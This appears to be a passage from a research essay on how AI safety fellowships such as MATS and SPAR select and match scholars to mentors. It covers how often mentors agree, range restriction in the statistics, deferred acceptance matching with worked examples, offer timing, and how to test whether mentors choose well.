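Another problem is that MATS compared the orders only among people each stream had ranked. Streams ranked 2.8% of the applications they received, so the comparison leaves out nearly all of a mentor's decisions. People with low composites usually made a mentor's list by being very good at something else, which people with high composites didn't need to be. A high composite is therefore a much weaker sign of a mentor's preference within the list than it is among all applicants.

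The effect is large. Suppose a mentor's opinion of all applicants to a stream correlates at 0.40 with the composite, both are roughly bell-shaped, and the mentor ranks only the top 3%. Among those people, the correlation falls to about 0.15, which is also the average across the 25 streams. That average could therefore come from mentors who mostly ignore the composite or from mentors who agree with it moderately well.

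Looking only at ranked applicants also hides differences between streams. Under the same assumptions, two mentors with correlations of 0.60 and 0.20 across all their applicants would have correlations of about 0.25 and 0.07 within their lists. MATS would need far longer lists than mentors produce to detect a gap that small. Comparing the composites of applicants each stream ranked with those of applicants it did not rank would work better, although lists of five would still make the results imprecise.

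### How often mentors chose the same people

The overlap between streams' lists indicates more directly how far mentors agree. By MATS's count, streams made 257 rankings in total, covering at most 189 different people.

If every application had the same 2.8% chance and mentors decided independently, the 257 rankings would have gone to about 215 people. (This estimate uses the midpoints of MATS's published ranges for how many streams people applied to.) If mentors had agreed completely, so that anyone who succeeded with one stream succeeded with every stream they applied to, the rankings would have gone to only about 30 people. The actual number is much closer to 215, though mentors agreed more often than they would have by chance.

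Comparing short lists exaggerates how much mentors disagree. Two mentors with similar opinions of 200 applicants may still choose different top fives, because many of the best applicants are almost equally good. Mentors may also have left out applicants they expected to lose to another stream. So despite the small overlap, mentors may still agree when comparing a typical strong applicant with a typical weak one.

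MATS also finds that applicants with higher composites received rankings from more streams, with a correlation of 0.25 among the 791 Empirical applicants who reached mentors. MATS takes this as a sign that the composite measures something most mentors like. That is probably partly true, but these applicants also applied to more streams, so more streams could rank them.

### When disagreement matters

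Disagreement is harmless when mentors are filling different jobs. If ARC rejects a good programmer who can't write proofs and a control stream accepts them, both mentors have chosen well. Forcing both mentors to use the same standard would give ARC people who can't do its research.

Random variation in mentors' decisions is wasteful when two mentors are filling the same job. If one rejects a strong applicant whom the other never sees, and the other accepts someone weaker, the program gets worse research for the same money. It is also unfair to the rejected applicant, who met the published criteria but lost a place because of when a mentor read their application.

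Whether mentors should select on personal taste is harder to judge. A mentor who likes intense people may supervise them better, and mentor and scholar may work together for more than a year if the scholar gets an extension. But a mentor can mistake similarity for ability and keep choosing people who share their manner or education. A mentor who publishes a preference, like the one in the founding track, at least saves other applicants' time. A hidden preference is unfair to people who couldn't have known about it, and nobody can ask whether it helps the research.

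Two streams can hold applicants to different standards for the same job even when their mentors judge well. Suppose the streams have identical projects, perfectly accurate mentors and equally strong applicants, and each ranks five people. If one has 200 applicants and the other has 50, the first ranks its top 2.5% and the second its top 10%. An applicant who is better than 95% of the others would make only the second list. The streams can fix this by sharing their applicants, as pooled streams do, but not by scoring them more carefully.

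### Checks on consistency

A program can measure noise, taste and fit by having pairs of mentors score the same applications. Staff would choose these at random from all the applications that reached the mentors, since sampling only finalists would make the mentors look less consistent than they are. Staff would remove names, employers and earlier scores so that neither the applicant's reputation nor the other mentor's opinion influences a score. This also removes some useful information, such as references, so the check covers only part of what mentors normally use.

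Each mentor would score the applications three times, with a few weeks between rounds. In the first two rounds, both mentors would score for their own projects. In the third, they would both score for one project that they had agreed on. If the parts of a score are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two sets of scores is the share of the variation that they have in common. With invented results, the calculation looks like this:

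| Comparison | Correlation | Parts in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same mentor, own project, twice | 0.7 | General strength, fit, taste |
| Two mentors, same project | 0.5 | General strength, fit |
| Two mentors, different projects | 0.3 | General strength |

Noise would then account for 30% of the variation in scores (1 − 0.7), taste for 20% (0.7 − 0.5), fit for 20% (0.5 − 0.3) and general strength for the remaining 30%. A program with these results should try to reduce noise first. If taste were the largest part, reading applications more carefully would help little, and the mentors would need to discuss what they are looking for.

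One pair of mentors is too few to measure noise, fit and taste. Ten pairs who each scored 20 applications would measure noise fairly well, but fit and taste only to within 10 to 20 percentage points. At ten minutes per application, the three rounds of scoring would take each mentor ten hours. Dropping the third round would cut that to under seven hours, and the program would still learn how much of the disagreement was noise. A mentor working alone can rescore a dozen old applications without looking at the first marks, which takes two hours and may be uncomfortable.

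Written criteria can reduce the differences caused by both noise and taste if mentors with similar projects write them together. One mentor may use a word like "independent" for someone who finishes an assigned experiment without help, while another uses it for someone who invents the experiment. Mentors can find these disagreements by scoring the same three or four old applications and discussing each large difference before they start on the new ones.

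Mentors may not judge each quality separately, even when they have separate criteria. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examines how mentors in four earlier cohorts rated their scholars on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the program's mission. A single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, compared with the 25% expected if the ratings had been unrelated and varied equally.

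MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. That is likely part of the reason, but people who are good at research may also know more about AI safety. Mentors can limit the halo effect by scoring every applicant on one criterion before moving on to the next. This works well when applicants answer separate questions, but mentors may have to read a long research proposal several times.

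A second reader helps most with applicants near the cutoff, because another opinion about someone far above or below it would rarely change the decision. Even near the cutoff, the benefit is modest. Suppose one applicant is really half a point better than another on a 10-point scale, and each reading has random errors with a standard deviation of one point. One reader ranks them correctly 64% of the time, and the average of two equally good readers does so 69% of the time.

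The second reader should know the agenda, so a co-mentor or former scholar is a better choice than a mentor from another track, who would judge fit differently. The second reader should score the applicants before seeing the first reader's score. If the two applicants are still tied, a third reading is unlikely to be worth the time, and the mentor can reasonably choose the person they would rather work with.

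## Turning mentors' rankings into offers

Someone still has to turn mentors' lists into offers, because the lists alone don't settle who gets a place. Two mentors may rank the same applicant first, while that applicant prefers a third mentor.

### Four methods in use

In summer 2024, mentors sent MATS a ranked list after their interviews. MATS offered the available places to the people at the top of each list and invited more people when someone declined.

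For winter 2027, MATS will combine mentors' and applicants' rankings, but it doesn't name the algorithm, and there seems to be no public description of it. Applicants rank their streams before most of the interviews, and MATS doesn't say whether they can change their rankings afterwards. They should be allowed to, since an interview is often the first time they talk to the mentor.

SPAR has no match, and it tells mentors they can take as many people as they are excited about, or nobody. Most mentors review applications as they arrive, but many spring 2026 applicants probably heard back at the same time, because SPAR told them on its website that decisions would go out by the end of that day.

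In a pooled stream, scholars get a mentor only after the pitches and the trial week. According to MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, applicants could name the mentors who interested them most, and scholars can also pitch projects of their own. MATS doesn't say who assigns the projects or how much the mentors' wishes count.

The trial week lets scholars find out whether a project is feasible and whether they like working on it, which they can't learn from an application. But it takes up one week of a ten-week program like the one in autumn 2026. Scholars must accept their place without knowing who will supervise them, and a mentor may get someone they would not have picked. ARC doesn't use a trial. According to MATS, it pairs each scholar with the mentor who best suits their skills and interests, and the two then agree on a project.

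### Deferred acceptance

Deferred acceptance is the standard method for combining two sets of rankings. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962; reprinted 2013) introduced it for college admissions, and it works the same way for streams.

The aim was a stable assignment. An assignment is unstable if an applicant prefers another stream to their own, and that stream either prefers the applicant to someone it took or has an empty place and would rather have the applicant than nobody. Both would then gain by breaking the assignment.

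The procedure has four steps:

1. Each applicant applies to their first choice.
2. Each stream holds on to the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the others. It doesn't accept anyone yet.
3. Each rejected applicant applies to their next choice. Streams compare the newcomers with the people they are holding, keep the best and reject the rest.
4. When no rejected applicant has a stream left to try, each stream accepts the people it is holding.

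A computer can do all this from the lists, so nobody has to apply again. Suppose there are four applicants and three streams with one place each:

| Applicant | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | B | C |
| Q | A | C | B |
| R | B | A | C |
| S | B | C | A |

| Stream | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | R | P | Q | S |
| B | P | R | S | Q |
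| C | Q | S | P | R |

When applicants propose, the procedure takes three rounds:

| Round | New applications | Held after the round | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and Q to A, R and S to B | P at A, R at B | Q, S |
| 2 | Q and S to C | P at A, R at B, Q at C | S |
| 3 | S to A | P at A, R at B, Q at C | S |

S has now tried every stream, so the result is P–A, R–B and Q–C.

Streams can also propose. In that case, A makes an offer to R, B to P and C to Q. Each applicant gets only one offer, so the procedure ends after one round with R–A, P–B and Q–C.

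Both results are stable. In the first, A would rather have R, but R prefers B. Q would rather be at A, but A prefers P. In the second, P would rather be at A, but A prefers R. S would accept any stream, but in both results every stream has someone it prefers to S.

Deferred acceptance always produces a stable result. If an applicant prefers another stream to the one they got, they must have applied to it earlier and been rejected for someone it ranked higher. A stream only ever replaces the people it holds with people it ranks higher, so it still has no reason to swap any of them for that applicant.

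### Who gains and when to rank honestly

P and R get their first choices when applicants propose and their second choices when streams propose. For A and B it is the other way around. Q, C and S get the same result either way.

Gale and Shapley prove that, in general, when applicants propose, every applicant does at least as well as in any other stable assignment. Roth, the economist who directed a redesign of the US match for medical residents, adds in his review *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007) that in the simple one-to-one case, the assignment reached this way is also the worst stable one for the other side. The same people go without a place in every stable assignment, so changing who proposes can't get S a place.

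When applicants propose, they can safely submit their honest rankings. Suppose S realizes that B is out of reach and puts C first. C holds S in the first round but drops S when Q applies in the second, so S gains nothing.

The trick would work under a procedure in which streams permanently accept people in each round. C would take S in the first round, and Q, whom C prefers, would arrive too late and end up without a place. Boston's public schools used to have a system that families could game, and the city adopted deferred acceptance partly to make honest ranking safe. MATS applicants can't tell which kind of procedure they face, but MATS could fix this by publishing a sentence about its algorithm.

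Streams don't have the same protection when applicants propose. If A lists only R, it rejects P in the first round. P then goes to B, which prefers P and drops R, and R goes to A. A gets its first choice by pretending nobody else is acceptable. This is risky, because if B had preferred R to P, A would have ended up with nobody. Applicants can try the same trick when streams propose. P could list only A, and would get it.

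Roth also shows that no procedure that always gives stable results can make honest ranking the best strategy for everyone. When streams propose, honesty is the best strategy for streams with one place, but not always for streams with several. A stream's offer for its second place can take someone away from another stream, which may then make an offer to the person holding the first stream's other offer.

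These tricks matter less in practice than in a small example. In the US medical match, which had more than 20,000 positions, Roth found few differences between stable assignments and very few chances to gain by lying. This was mainly because most applicants ranked no more than 15 hospital programs, so few had several realistic alternatives.

As in the medical match, which side proposes probably makes little difference in fellowships. MATS counts 257 rankings for summer 2026. Even if these went to only 170 people, rather than the maximum of 189, at most 87 people can have been on two or more lists. For anyone on just one list, it makes no difference which side proposes. MATS might as well let applicants propose, since they can then all safely rank mentors honestly, and mentors lose little.

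### What happened in summer 2026

By May 10, 2026, 108 people had accepted an offer for the summer cohort. MATS compares the stream each person joined with the preference list they had submitted:

| Position of the stream on the scholar's list | Scholars | Share of all 108 | Share of the 90 with a listed stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37% | 44% |
| Second | 21 | 19% | 23% |
| Third | 5 | 5% | 6% |
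| Fourth or lower | 24 | 22% | 27% |
| Not on a list | 18 | 17% | – |

In total, 61% joined one of their top three choices. According to the methods note, the 17% in the last row are 18 people who hadn't submitted a list, rather than people who joined a stream they hadn't listed. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* gives about 73% for the top three, which is the share among the other 90.

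These results are better than chance. If each scholar had joined a random stream from those they applied to, about 17% would have joined their first choice and 44% one of their top three, given how many streams ranked applicants typically applied to. Both figures would be somewhat higher if people on two mentors' lists joined the stream they preferred. The matching process may explain some of the improvement over chance. But applicants also tend to prefer streams that suit them and probably write better answers for those streams, so mentors would favor them even without seeing their preferences.

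The table covers only people who accepted, and people who received an offer from a low choice were presumably more likely to turn it down. Between 32% and 46% of all offers came from the applicant's first choice, depending on how many of the 18 unaccepted offers did. The table also leaves out the waiting list and the more than 800 applicants who reached the streams without being on any mentor's list. A program could give every scholar their first choice by admitting only people whose first choice wanted them, but it might reject many stronger applicants.

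An applicant's first choice also may not have been their real favorite. Applicants could only list streams they had applied to, and some may have left out a favorite mentor they thought they had no chance with. Others may have moved a less competitive stream up the list to improve their chances. MATS doesn't report how high the scholars were on the mentors' lists, so mentors may have done better or worse than applicants at getting the matches they wanted.

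MATS could check whether the assignment was stable. For each scholar, staff would look at the streams the scholar had listed above the one they joined. If the mentors of one of those streams had ranked the scholar above someone they took, or had left a place empty, the scholar and those mentors would have a reason to object. A short program could count these scholar-stream pairs for the whole cohort.

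Even a stable assignment may not contain the best pairings for research, because rankings don't show how strong a preference is. In the example, A may consider R and P almost equal, while B may have a project that only P can do. When applicants propose, P still goes to A. B's mentor could explain the problem to the program, but other mentors would soon make the same claim about their own projects, even when it wasn't true.

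### When several mentors want the same person

Mentors compete for some of the same applicants. If they make their own offers, one applicant may hold several offers for days while the mentors wait.

The wait can make the final pairings worse. Suppose that in the example, applicants have to answer at once and can't change their minds. A makes an offer to R, B to P and C to Q. P and Q accept, but R takes a job elsewhere. A would now like P, who would also prefer A but has already accepted B. Q has accepted C, so A gets S, and A and S are each other's last choice. If R had dropped out before a deferred acceptance match, the pairings would have been P–A, S–B and Q–C, and everyone still in the process except B would have been at least as well off.

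A central match is a good remedy because it works through the refusals before anyone receives an offer. It also lets a mentor safely rank a very popular applicant first, since the next person on the list is still available if the favorite goes elsewhere. But nobody can get an offer until the slowest mentor has sent in a list, and applicants lose the chance to talk to several mentors while holding offers.

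Programs can save mentors some interviews by telling them who is likely to come. According to *Student Selection*, mentors in MPower, a research program at the University of Maryland, see whether a student ranked their project first, second or third, and how the student ranked the others. But Gale and Shapley warned that applicants may reasonably fear that telling a college it is their third choice will hurt their chances. If mentors can see the rankings, an applicant may have to choose between an honest list and a good interview. MATS would do better to keep the lists hidden until the match, even if mentors waste some interviews.

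Competition is less of a problem at SPAR, because its projects are part-time and some people can do two. According to an older version of its website, SPAR set no limit on how many projects a person could accept, and organizers stepped in only when the total passed 30 hours a week.

### Short deadlines and rolling decisions

Roth describes how American hospitals, without coordination, competed for new doctors by hiring them earlier and earlier. By 1945 they were hiring almost two years before graduation. Medical schools then stopped the early hiring by agreeing to withhold information about students until a fixed date. But when a hospital's first choice refused, its next choices had often accepted other jobs, so hospitals began demanding immediate answers. In the early 1950s the profession turned to a central match.

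American psychologists also found that a common date isn't enough on its own. Their employers made offers by telephone from 9 a.m. on a single day, and candidates could hold only one offer at a time. This was close to deferred acceptance, except that it stopped at 4 p.m. whether or not everyone had finished. Employers therefore asked candidates to promise in advance to accept, and began by calling those who had promised. The psychologists moved to a central match in 1999.

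Fellowships that make individual offers should therefore allow time for several refusals in a row. If each person has three days to answer and four people turn down a place, the fifth may not get an offer for 12 days. The mentor has to wait, and the fifth person gets less notice.

A match within MATS also doesn't help someone who is waiting to hear from Astra. Brown University's *Fall SPRINT Overview* tells students to rank only SPRINT fellowships they would accept, because they get one match and can't swap it for another. Such a strict rule prevents refusals, but AI safety applicants would have to commit before they knew their other options. MATS has at least nine weeks between its November offers and the start of the winter 2027 program, so it could probably give people two weeks to decide. People on the waiting list would then have less time to arrange visas or leave their jobs.

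A similar problem arises when one stream decides early. Ha explains that Neel Nanda's stream opens before the others to leave time for the trial phase. A stream that decides first can secure people who might have preferred another mentor. The trial is a good reason for Nanda's schedule, but if mentors without a trial copied it, MATS mentors could end up racing to make offers first, as the hospitals did.

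Rolling decisions favor people who apply early. Suppose a mentor with one place takes the first applicant who is good enough, and five equally good people apply at random times during the application period. Someone who applies a tenth of the way through gets the place if the other four all apply later, which has a 66% chance (0.9 to the power of four). For someone who applies halfway through, the chance is 6%. If the mentor waited for the deadline and chose among the five at random, each would have a 20% chance.

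In spring 2026 these two applicants would have been about 11 days apart. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* gave December 17 as the opening date, and *SPAR Spring 2026* gave January 14 as the deadline. Someone with exams before the holidays may not have been able to apply early.

Mentors have a good reason to like rolling decisions, though. If 50 people apply and five of them are good enough, the mentor will read 8.5 applications on average before finding one. Stopping there instead of reading all 50 saves almost seven hours at ten minutes per application. The mentor may also get a good scholar who would otherwise have gone to someone else.

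The fairest remedy is for mentors to read applications early but decide after the deadline, which takes them those seven hours. A mentor with two places could compromise by filling one halfway through the application period and keeping the other open until the end, as long as applicants know the dates. Some projects can't wait. In fall 2025, a few SPAR projects started before the rest of the program, and their mentors concentrated on applications from the first two weeks.

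### Empty places and mentors who withdraw

In MATS's summer 2026 data, the mentors of five of the 46 streams ranked nobody, although those streams had received 1,041 applications in total. MATS doesn't explain why. The mentors may have found nobody suitable, or they may have withdrawn. The mentors of another ten streams ranked one to three people, so some of those streams may have had no reserve candidates.

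A mentor with two places should rank more than two people. If each person on the list has a 60% chance of being available, independently of the others, the chance of filling both places is 36% with a list of two and 91% with a list of five. A longer list requires more interviews and makes the mentor more likely to spend months with someone they were unsure about. Mentors should leave out anyone they would rather not supervise, even if a place stays empty.

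Changing the algorithm won't fill these places. Roth proved that a hospital with an empty position in one stable assignment gets exactly the same people in every stable assignment. This disappointed people who had hoped a new algorithm would send more doctors to rural hospitals.

Moving the places does help. CaRMS, which runs the match for medical residents in Canada, lets faculties transfer unfilled positions to another program while the match is still running. In the example, suppose C ranks nobody and its place goes to B. B can take both R and S, so S, who had no place before, joins their first choice. Q goes without a place, because C was the only stream that would have taken them. C's mentor gives up the chance to find someone later, and B's mentor needs enough time for a second scholar. Both would have to agree to the transfer before the match.

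A program could also hold a second round to fill the places left empty after the first. In the match for psychology internships, programs that find nobody acceptable submit an empty list, and National Matching Services' *Algorithm & Rankings* explains that their places then carry over to a second phase. In summer 2026, MATS could have shown the 63 people on its waiting list to the five streams that had no ranked list. Each of these people already had at least one mentor who wanted them. A second round would have taken more of everyone's time, and the mentors might still have found nobody who fit their projects.

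If a mentor withdraws before the match, the program can run it without them. A withdrawal after the offers is much harder to handle. Suppose the match has produced P–A, R–B and Q–C, and A's mentor then takes a new job. If the program ran the match again, P would go to B and R would lose a place they had already accepted. The program can't reasonably do that, so it has to keep R at B and find another mentor for P.

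Each stream could name a backup mentor in advance. The backup would have to keep some time free for a scholar they didn't choose and would probably never need to supervise. This is easier in pooled streams, since other mentors already know the scholars and have projects to offer.

### Places with two mentors

Some fellowship places have two mentors, who may prefer different applicants. In one autumn 2026 stream on scheming (AI systems that pursue hidden goals), two mentors share the supervision, and how much time a scholar spends with each depends on the project. If each mentor submitted a separate ranking, the match might give them different people for the same place.

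The simplest remedy is for co-mentors to make a joint list. They have to spend time agreeing on it, and they may settle on someone who is neither's first choice. They can avoid this by giving one mentor the final say, but the other may then put less effort into supervision. The Anthropic Stream adds co-mentors after it has assigned the projects, so they don't have to agree on a scholar beforehand, but they have little say in who the scholar is.

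A stream with two places may also want two different kinds of people. According to National Matching Services' *Multiple Rank Order Lists*, a residency program can submit a separate list for each kind, and if everyone on one list goes elsewhere, its place can pass to the other list. An AI safety stream could use this to look for one engineer and one mathematician, though its mentors would have to prepare more lists and might still end up with two engineers.

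The method fails if mentors will accept two people only as a pair. Suppose the mentors in stream T will take an engineer and a mathematician together but won't take either alone. The mentors in stream U have one place and would take either, but they prefer the engineer. The engineer prefers T, and the mathematician prefers U.

No assignment is stable here. If T gets both people, the mathematician leaves for U, which has an empty place. T then drops the engineer, and U replaces the mathematician with the engineer, whom it prefers. The mathematician now has no place, and the engineer still prefers T, so both go back to T and the cycle starts again.

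Roth gives an equivalent example of a married couple who will only move if both get jobs. More than a thousand people a year entered the US medical match as part of a couple, and the match still almost always found a stable assignment. A fellowship with one or two such streams would therefore probably find one too. If it ran into a cycle, it could ask T's mentors to accept one scholar without the other, but they would then need a project that one person can do alone.

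## Checking whether mentors' choices turn out well

Matching can give mentors more of the applicants they want, even if other applicants would have been better choices. To test whether mentors choose better than a central panel, a program would have to look at fellowship places for which the two prefer different applicants. It would then need someone with no stake in either choice to assess how well each applicant would do under the same mentor. No AI safety fellowship appears to have published such a comparison.

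High ratings for mentors' scholars don't show that mentors choose better than a panel would, because a panel's picks might have earned the same ratings. Evidence that a central score predicts ratings badly doesn't show this either, because mentors' own judgments may predict them just as badly.

### Mentors rate the people they chose

At MATS, the mentor who picked a scholar usually also rates them. Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) tested how choosing a person affects later ratings of them, using 298 business students. Some students chose which of three fictitious employees to promote, while others learned that someone else had made the choice. All then saw figures suggesting that the promoted employee was doing badly. The students who had made the choice rated that employee higher than the other students did.

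Managers' earlier hiring recommendations can bias how they rate people's work, which psychologists call escalation bias. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) measured this bias by comparing managers' ratings with those of outside experts. Each manager in the experiment supervised three people: one they had recommended hiring, one they had passed over, and one who already worked for them. All three answered questions about a business case, and their manager and three experts graded the answers. In all four versions of the experiment, managers either overrated the person they had recommended or underrated the person they had passed over. Paying managers for accuracy didn't remove the bias.

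In three of the versions, employees who had no part in the hiring also favored the manager's pick. A research manager at MATS who knows whom a mentor wanted may therefore not be an independent judge either.

The bias may be smaller in a fellowship, where a mentor sees three months of work instead of two short answers. But Angelovski and colleagues describe a 1988 field study in which Schoorman found the same bias among supervisors rating their employees in a large public organization.

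Scholars whom mentors rate highly on one of the four ratings tend to get high ratings on the others, so the ratings are not four separate checks on a mentor's choice. A mentor who wants to feel good about a choice could raise all four, but the pattern alone doesn't show whether mentors are biased or whether they choose well.

MATS also gets an outside judgment of its scholars' work from reviewers, who score each scholar's research plan. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between these scores and mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, or about 0.13 combined (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25). Such weak agreement is a reason not to rely on mentors' ratings alone. It doesn't show that the mentors are wrong, because a plan describes what someone intends to do, not how well they do it. Noise also lowers the correlation.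 If half the variation in both the reviewers' scores and the mentors' ratings were noise, a true correlation of 0.26 would appear as 0.13.

Mentors also affect scholars' publication records, although these look more objective. Mentors often help write the papers, and their endorsement helps decide who gets an extension. In MATS's publication data, 94% of the summer 2024 scholars who apparently stayed for the extension had published, compared with 62% of the others. Better researchers are more likely to get an extension, but a mentor who overrates a scholar may also improve that scholar's publication record.

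### Rejected applicants who got in anyway

Mentors rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done in the fellowship. Following those people's careers helps only a little, because they didn't get the fellowship's training, funding and contacts.

Dutch medical schools could once observe some of the applicants they had rejected, because a lottery admitted them anyway. In *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students*, Vos, Wouters and colleagues (2019) followed students who entered a school in Amsterdam between 2006 and 2009. The school first scored applicants' activities and motivation, then gave multiple-choice tests to those who passed that stage. Everyone it rejected automatically entered a lottery that favored people with better school grades. Others applied only to the lottery.

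| How the student got in | Students | Degree within 3 years | Degree within 4 years | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 416 | 64% | 81% | 7% |
| Rejected after the tests, then lottery | 57 | 51% | 79% | 4% |
| Rejected on activities and motivation, then lottery | 169 | 57% | 80% | 8% |
| Withdrew from selection, then lottery | 42 | 43% | 71% | 17% |
| Lottery only | 366 | 52% | 74% | 9% |

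Vos and colleagues found no significant difference between the selected students and either rejected group, but their results don't rule one out. Of the two rejected groups combined, 56% finished within three years, 8 percentage points fewer than among the selected students (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 16). After four years, the gap was only about one point. The selected students had a clearer advantage over people who had never tried to be selected, so much of the benefit may have come from the students' willingness to go through a demanding process.

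These results are weak evidence about whether mentors choose well, because the school compared a panel with a lottery rather than with a supervisor, and measured progress through a medical degree rather than research. The design is more useful to fellowships than the result. Without the lottery, the school would have seen only that its selected students did well, and might have credited its selection process even though the rejected students did almost as well.

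### Why good judgment can look poor among scholars

Selection also makes it hard to learn from the scholars themselves, because it shrinks correlations among them, just as it does within mentors' lists. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose a mentor's scores for all applicants have a correlation of 0.5 with how good each applicant's research would be, and the mentor takes the top 5%. The correlation among the people selected is

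r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

where r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the standard deviation of the scores among those selected, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. For bell-shaped scores, u is 0.37 in the top 5%, so

r′ = 0.37 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.25 + 0.137 × 0.25) ≈ 0.21

| Applicants taken | u | Correlation among those taken |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 |
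| Top half | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Top 20% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Top 5% | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The mentor's judgment is equally good in every row. In the last row, the scholars are on average one standard deviation better than the average applicant, but a program that looked only at the scholars might think the mentor was choosing almost at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21, the program would need results for about 175 scholars, more than MATS has ever had in one cohort.

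The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter at every score, and that the mentor selects on this score alone. If the mentor also considers other qualities, the correlation among scholars can become negative, because scholars with low scores needed another strength to get in.

### What MATS's ratings imply about mentors

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses regressions to relate mentors' ratings to what MATS knew about scholars when they applied. The predictors were coding scores, education and three measures of experience, plus four scores from central reviewers in the later two cohorts. They explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings in the three cohorts. The 34% contradicts MATS's summary, which puts the maximum at about 25%.

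Even these figures overstate predictive power, because MATS fitted and tested each regression on the same scholars. With n scholars, p random predictors would explain p / (n − 1) of the variance on average. The last column corrects for this.

| Cohort | Scholars | Predictors | Variance explained | Expected from random predictors | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% | About 0% |
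| Summer 2025 | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The sample sizes are also uncertain, since MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists only 37 and 58 scholars for the first two cohorts.

These results suggest that a panel with only this information would have trouble predicting which admitted scholars would get the best ratings. They don't show whether mentors would do better. Mentors also had interviews and their own tasks to go on, but MATS didn't test whether mentors' rankings of their scholars predicted the ratings. Range restriction probably lowers the figures too, so the same information might predict ratings much better among all applicants.

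A panel of people may do better than an automated score. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four scores from human reviewers explained 16% of the variance in one cohort and 18% in another. A language model's counts of applicants' skills and experience explained 5% and 6%. After the same correction as above, the figures are about 12% for the reviewers and 1% for the model. This is modest evidence that human reviewers can recognize some of what mentors later value. It doesn't show that reviewers could replace mentors, who had already approved everyone in the sample. The comparison is also unfair to the composite score, which uses more than these counts.

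It is also hard to tell from the ratings whether references predict how well scholars do. Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization were more likely to be on a mentor's list in summer 2026, perhaps because mentors trust people they know. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that winter 2026 scholars with such a referee had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Even if it were real, a mentor who trusted a friend's recommendation might later rate the scholar generously for the same reason.

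The average ratings don't show that central review made things worse, or much better. Winter 2026, the first cohort selected partly through central review, averaged 7.52 out of 10, compared with 7.24 for the previous two cohorts combined. MATS sees no clear jump in quality. The quartiles imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the rise of 0.28 is about twice its standard error. The rise could be real, but MATS was also admitting a smaller share of prospective mentors by then, and those mentors may have supervised better or graded more generously. Mentors still made the final choices in winter 2026, so even a real rise wouldn't show that a panel chooses better than they do.

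In MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, coding test scores predicted admission in three cohorts, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Their correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, or about −0.09 combined (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.05). At first sight, this counts against mentors, because they and the reviewers seem to have valued a skill that made no difference.

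However, the same result could come from mentors who gave coding exactly the right weight, because a weak coder needed other strengths to get in. The individual ratings fit this explanation. Better coders got lower ratings for commitment to the program's mission in all three cohorts, with a combined correlation of about −0.25. This is probably because some weaker coders got in partly for their commitment, not because learning to code makes people less committed. The coding results therefore don't show that mentors chose badly.

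MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* tests a central score instead of mentors' choices. Among 87 people who did the pooled stream's take-home task in summer 2026, the composite score correlated at 0.05 with the result (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26). A panel using only the composite could not have predicted who would do well on the task. But these people had already passed two rounds of selection. If that left their composites varying half as much as those of all applicants (an assumption), the upper end of the interval would correspond to a correlation of almost 0.5 in the whole pool. Nobody has published evidence that people who do well on the take-home become better scholars, so good results on it don't show that the stream chose well.

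The take-home data could later show how some rejected applicants turned out. Other streams ranked about 23 (29%) of the 80 people whom the pooled stream rejected after the task. If those who became scholars elsewhere do excellent work, the pooled stream may have relied too much on its task.

For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS could compare central scores, mentors' rankings and later results for the same people. The program ended in August, but MATS doesn't appear to have published any ratings or outcomes by early October. Once it has those results, it could look at the applicants whom streams ranked but the composite alone would have excluded, up to 26 people in MATS's data. If they do as well as the other scholars, the mentors were right to want them and the composite undervalued them. Even if all 26 joined, MATS could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 points or more.

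### Evidence from doctoral admissions

Some doctoral programs let a supervisor decide whom to admit, and others leave the decision to a committee. In many biology programs, students choose a laboratory only after rotations, which are short trial periods in several laboratories. Comparing the later research of students chosen in these different ways could help show whether mentors choose well, but studies that do this are hard to find.

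The closest comparison comes from Germany, where professors have traditionally recruited doctoral students from among their own students, while newer structured programs more often have formal admissions. *Regulations and practices of structured doctoral education in the life sciences* compares graduates of both and finds much smaller differences in their training than expected. This is weak evidence about selection because it concerns graduates' training, not the quality of their research, and leaves out everyone who quit. The structured programs also used formal and informal admissions equally often whether or not their rules provided for them, so a supervisor may have chosen some of the students whom a committee officially admitted.

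There is also little evidence on rotations. *Finding a Fit* notes that little is known about how students judge their compatibility with a laboratory after their rotations. In Physics Today's *The intricacies of graduate adviser selection*, the physicist Amanda Weltman warns that supervisors who accept students before a program starts are less able to check that the match is good. Her concern applies to ordinary MATS streams, where a mentor may have met an applicant for only half an hour. However, a doctorate lasts for years, so a few weeks of rotations are worthwhile even if they prevent only some bad matches, whereas three weeks of rotations would take up a quarter of a twelve-week fellowship.

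Even a large difference between doctoral programs would be hard to interpret. Supervisors often pick students they have taught, who may have done well in any program, and programs also differ in funding and supervision.

### Tests a program could run

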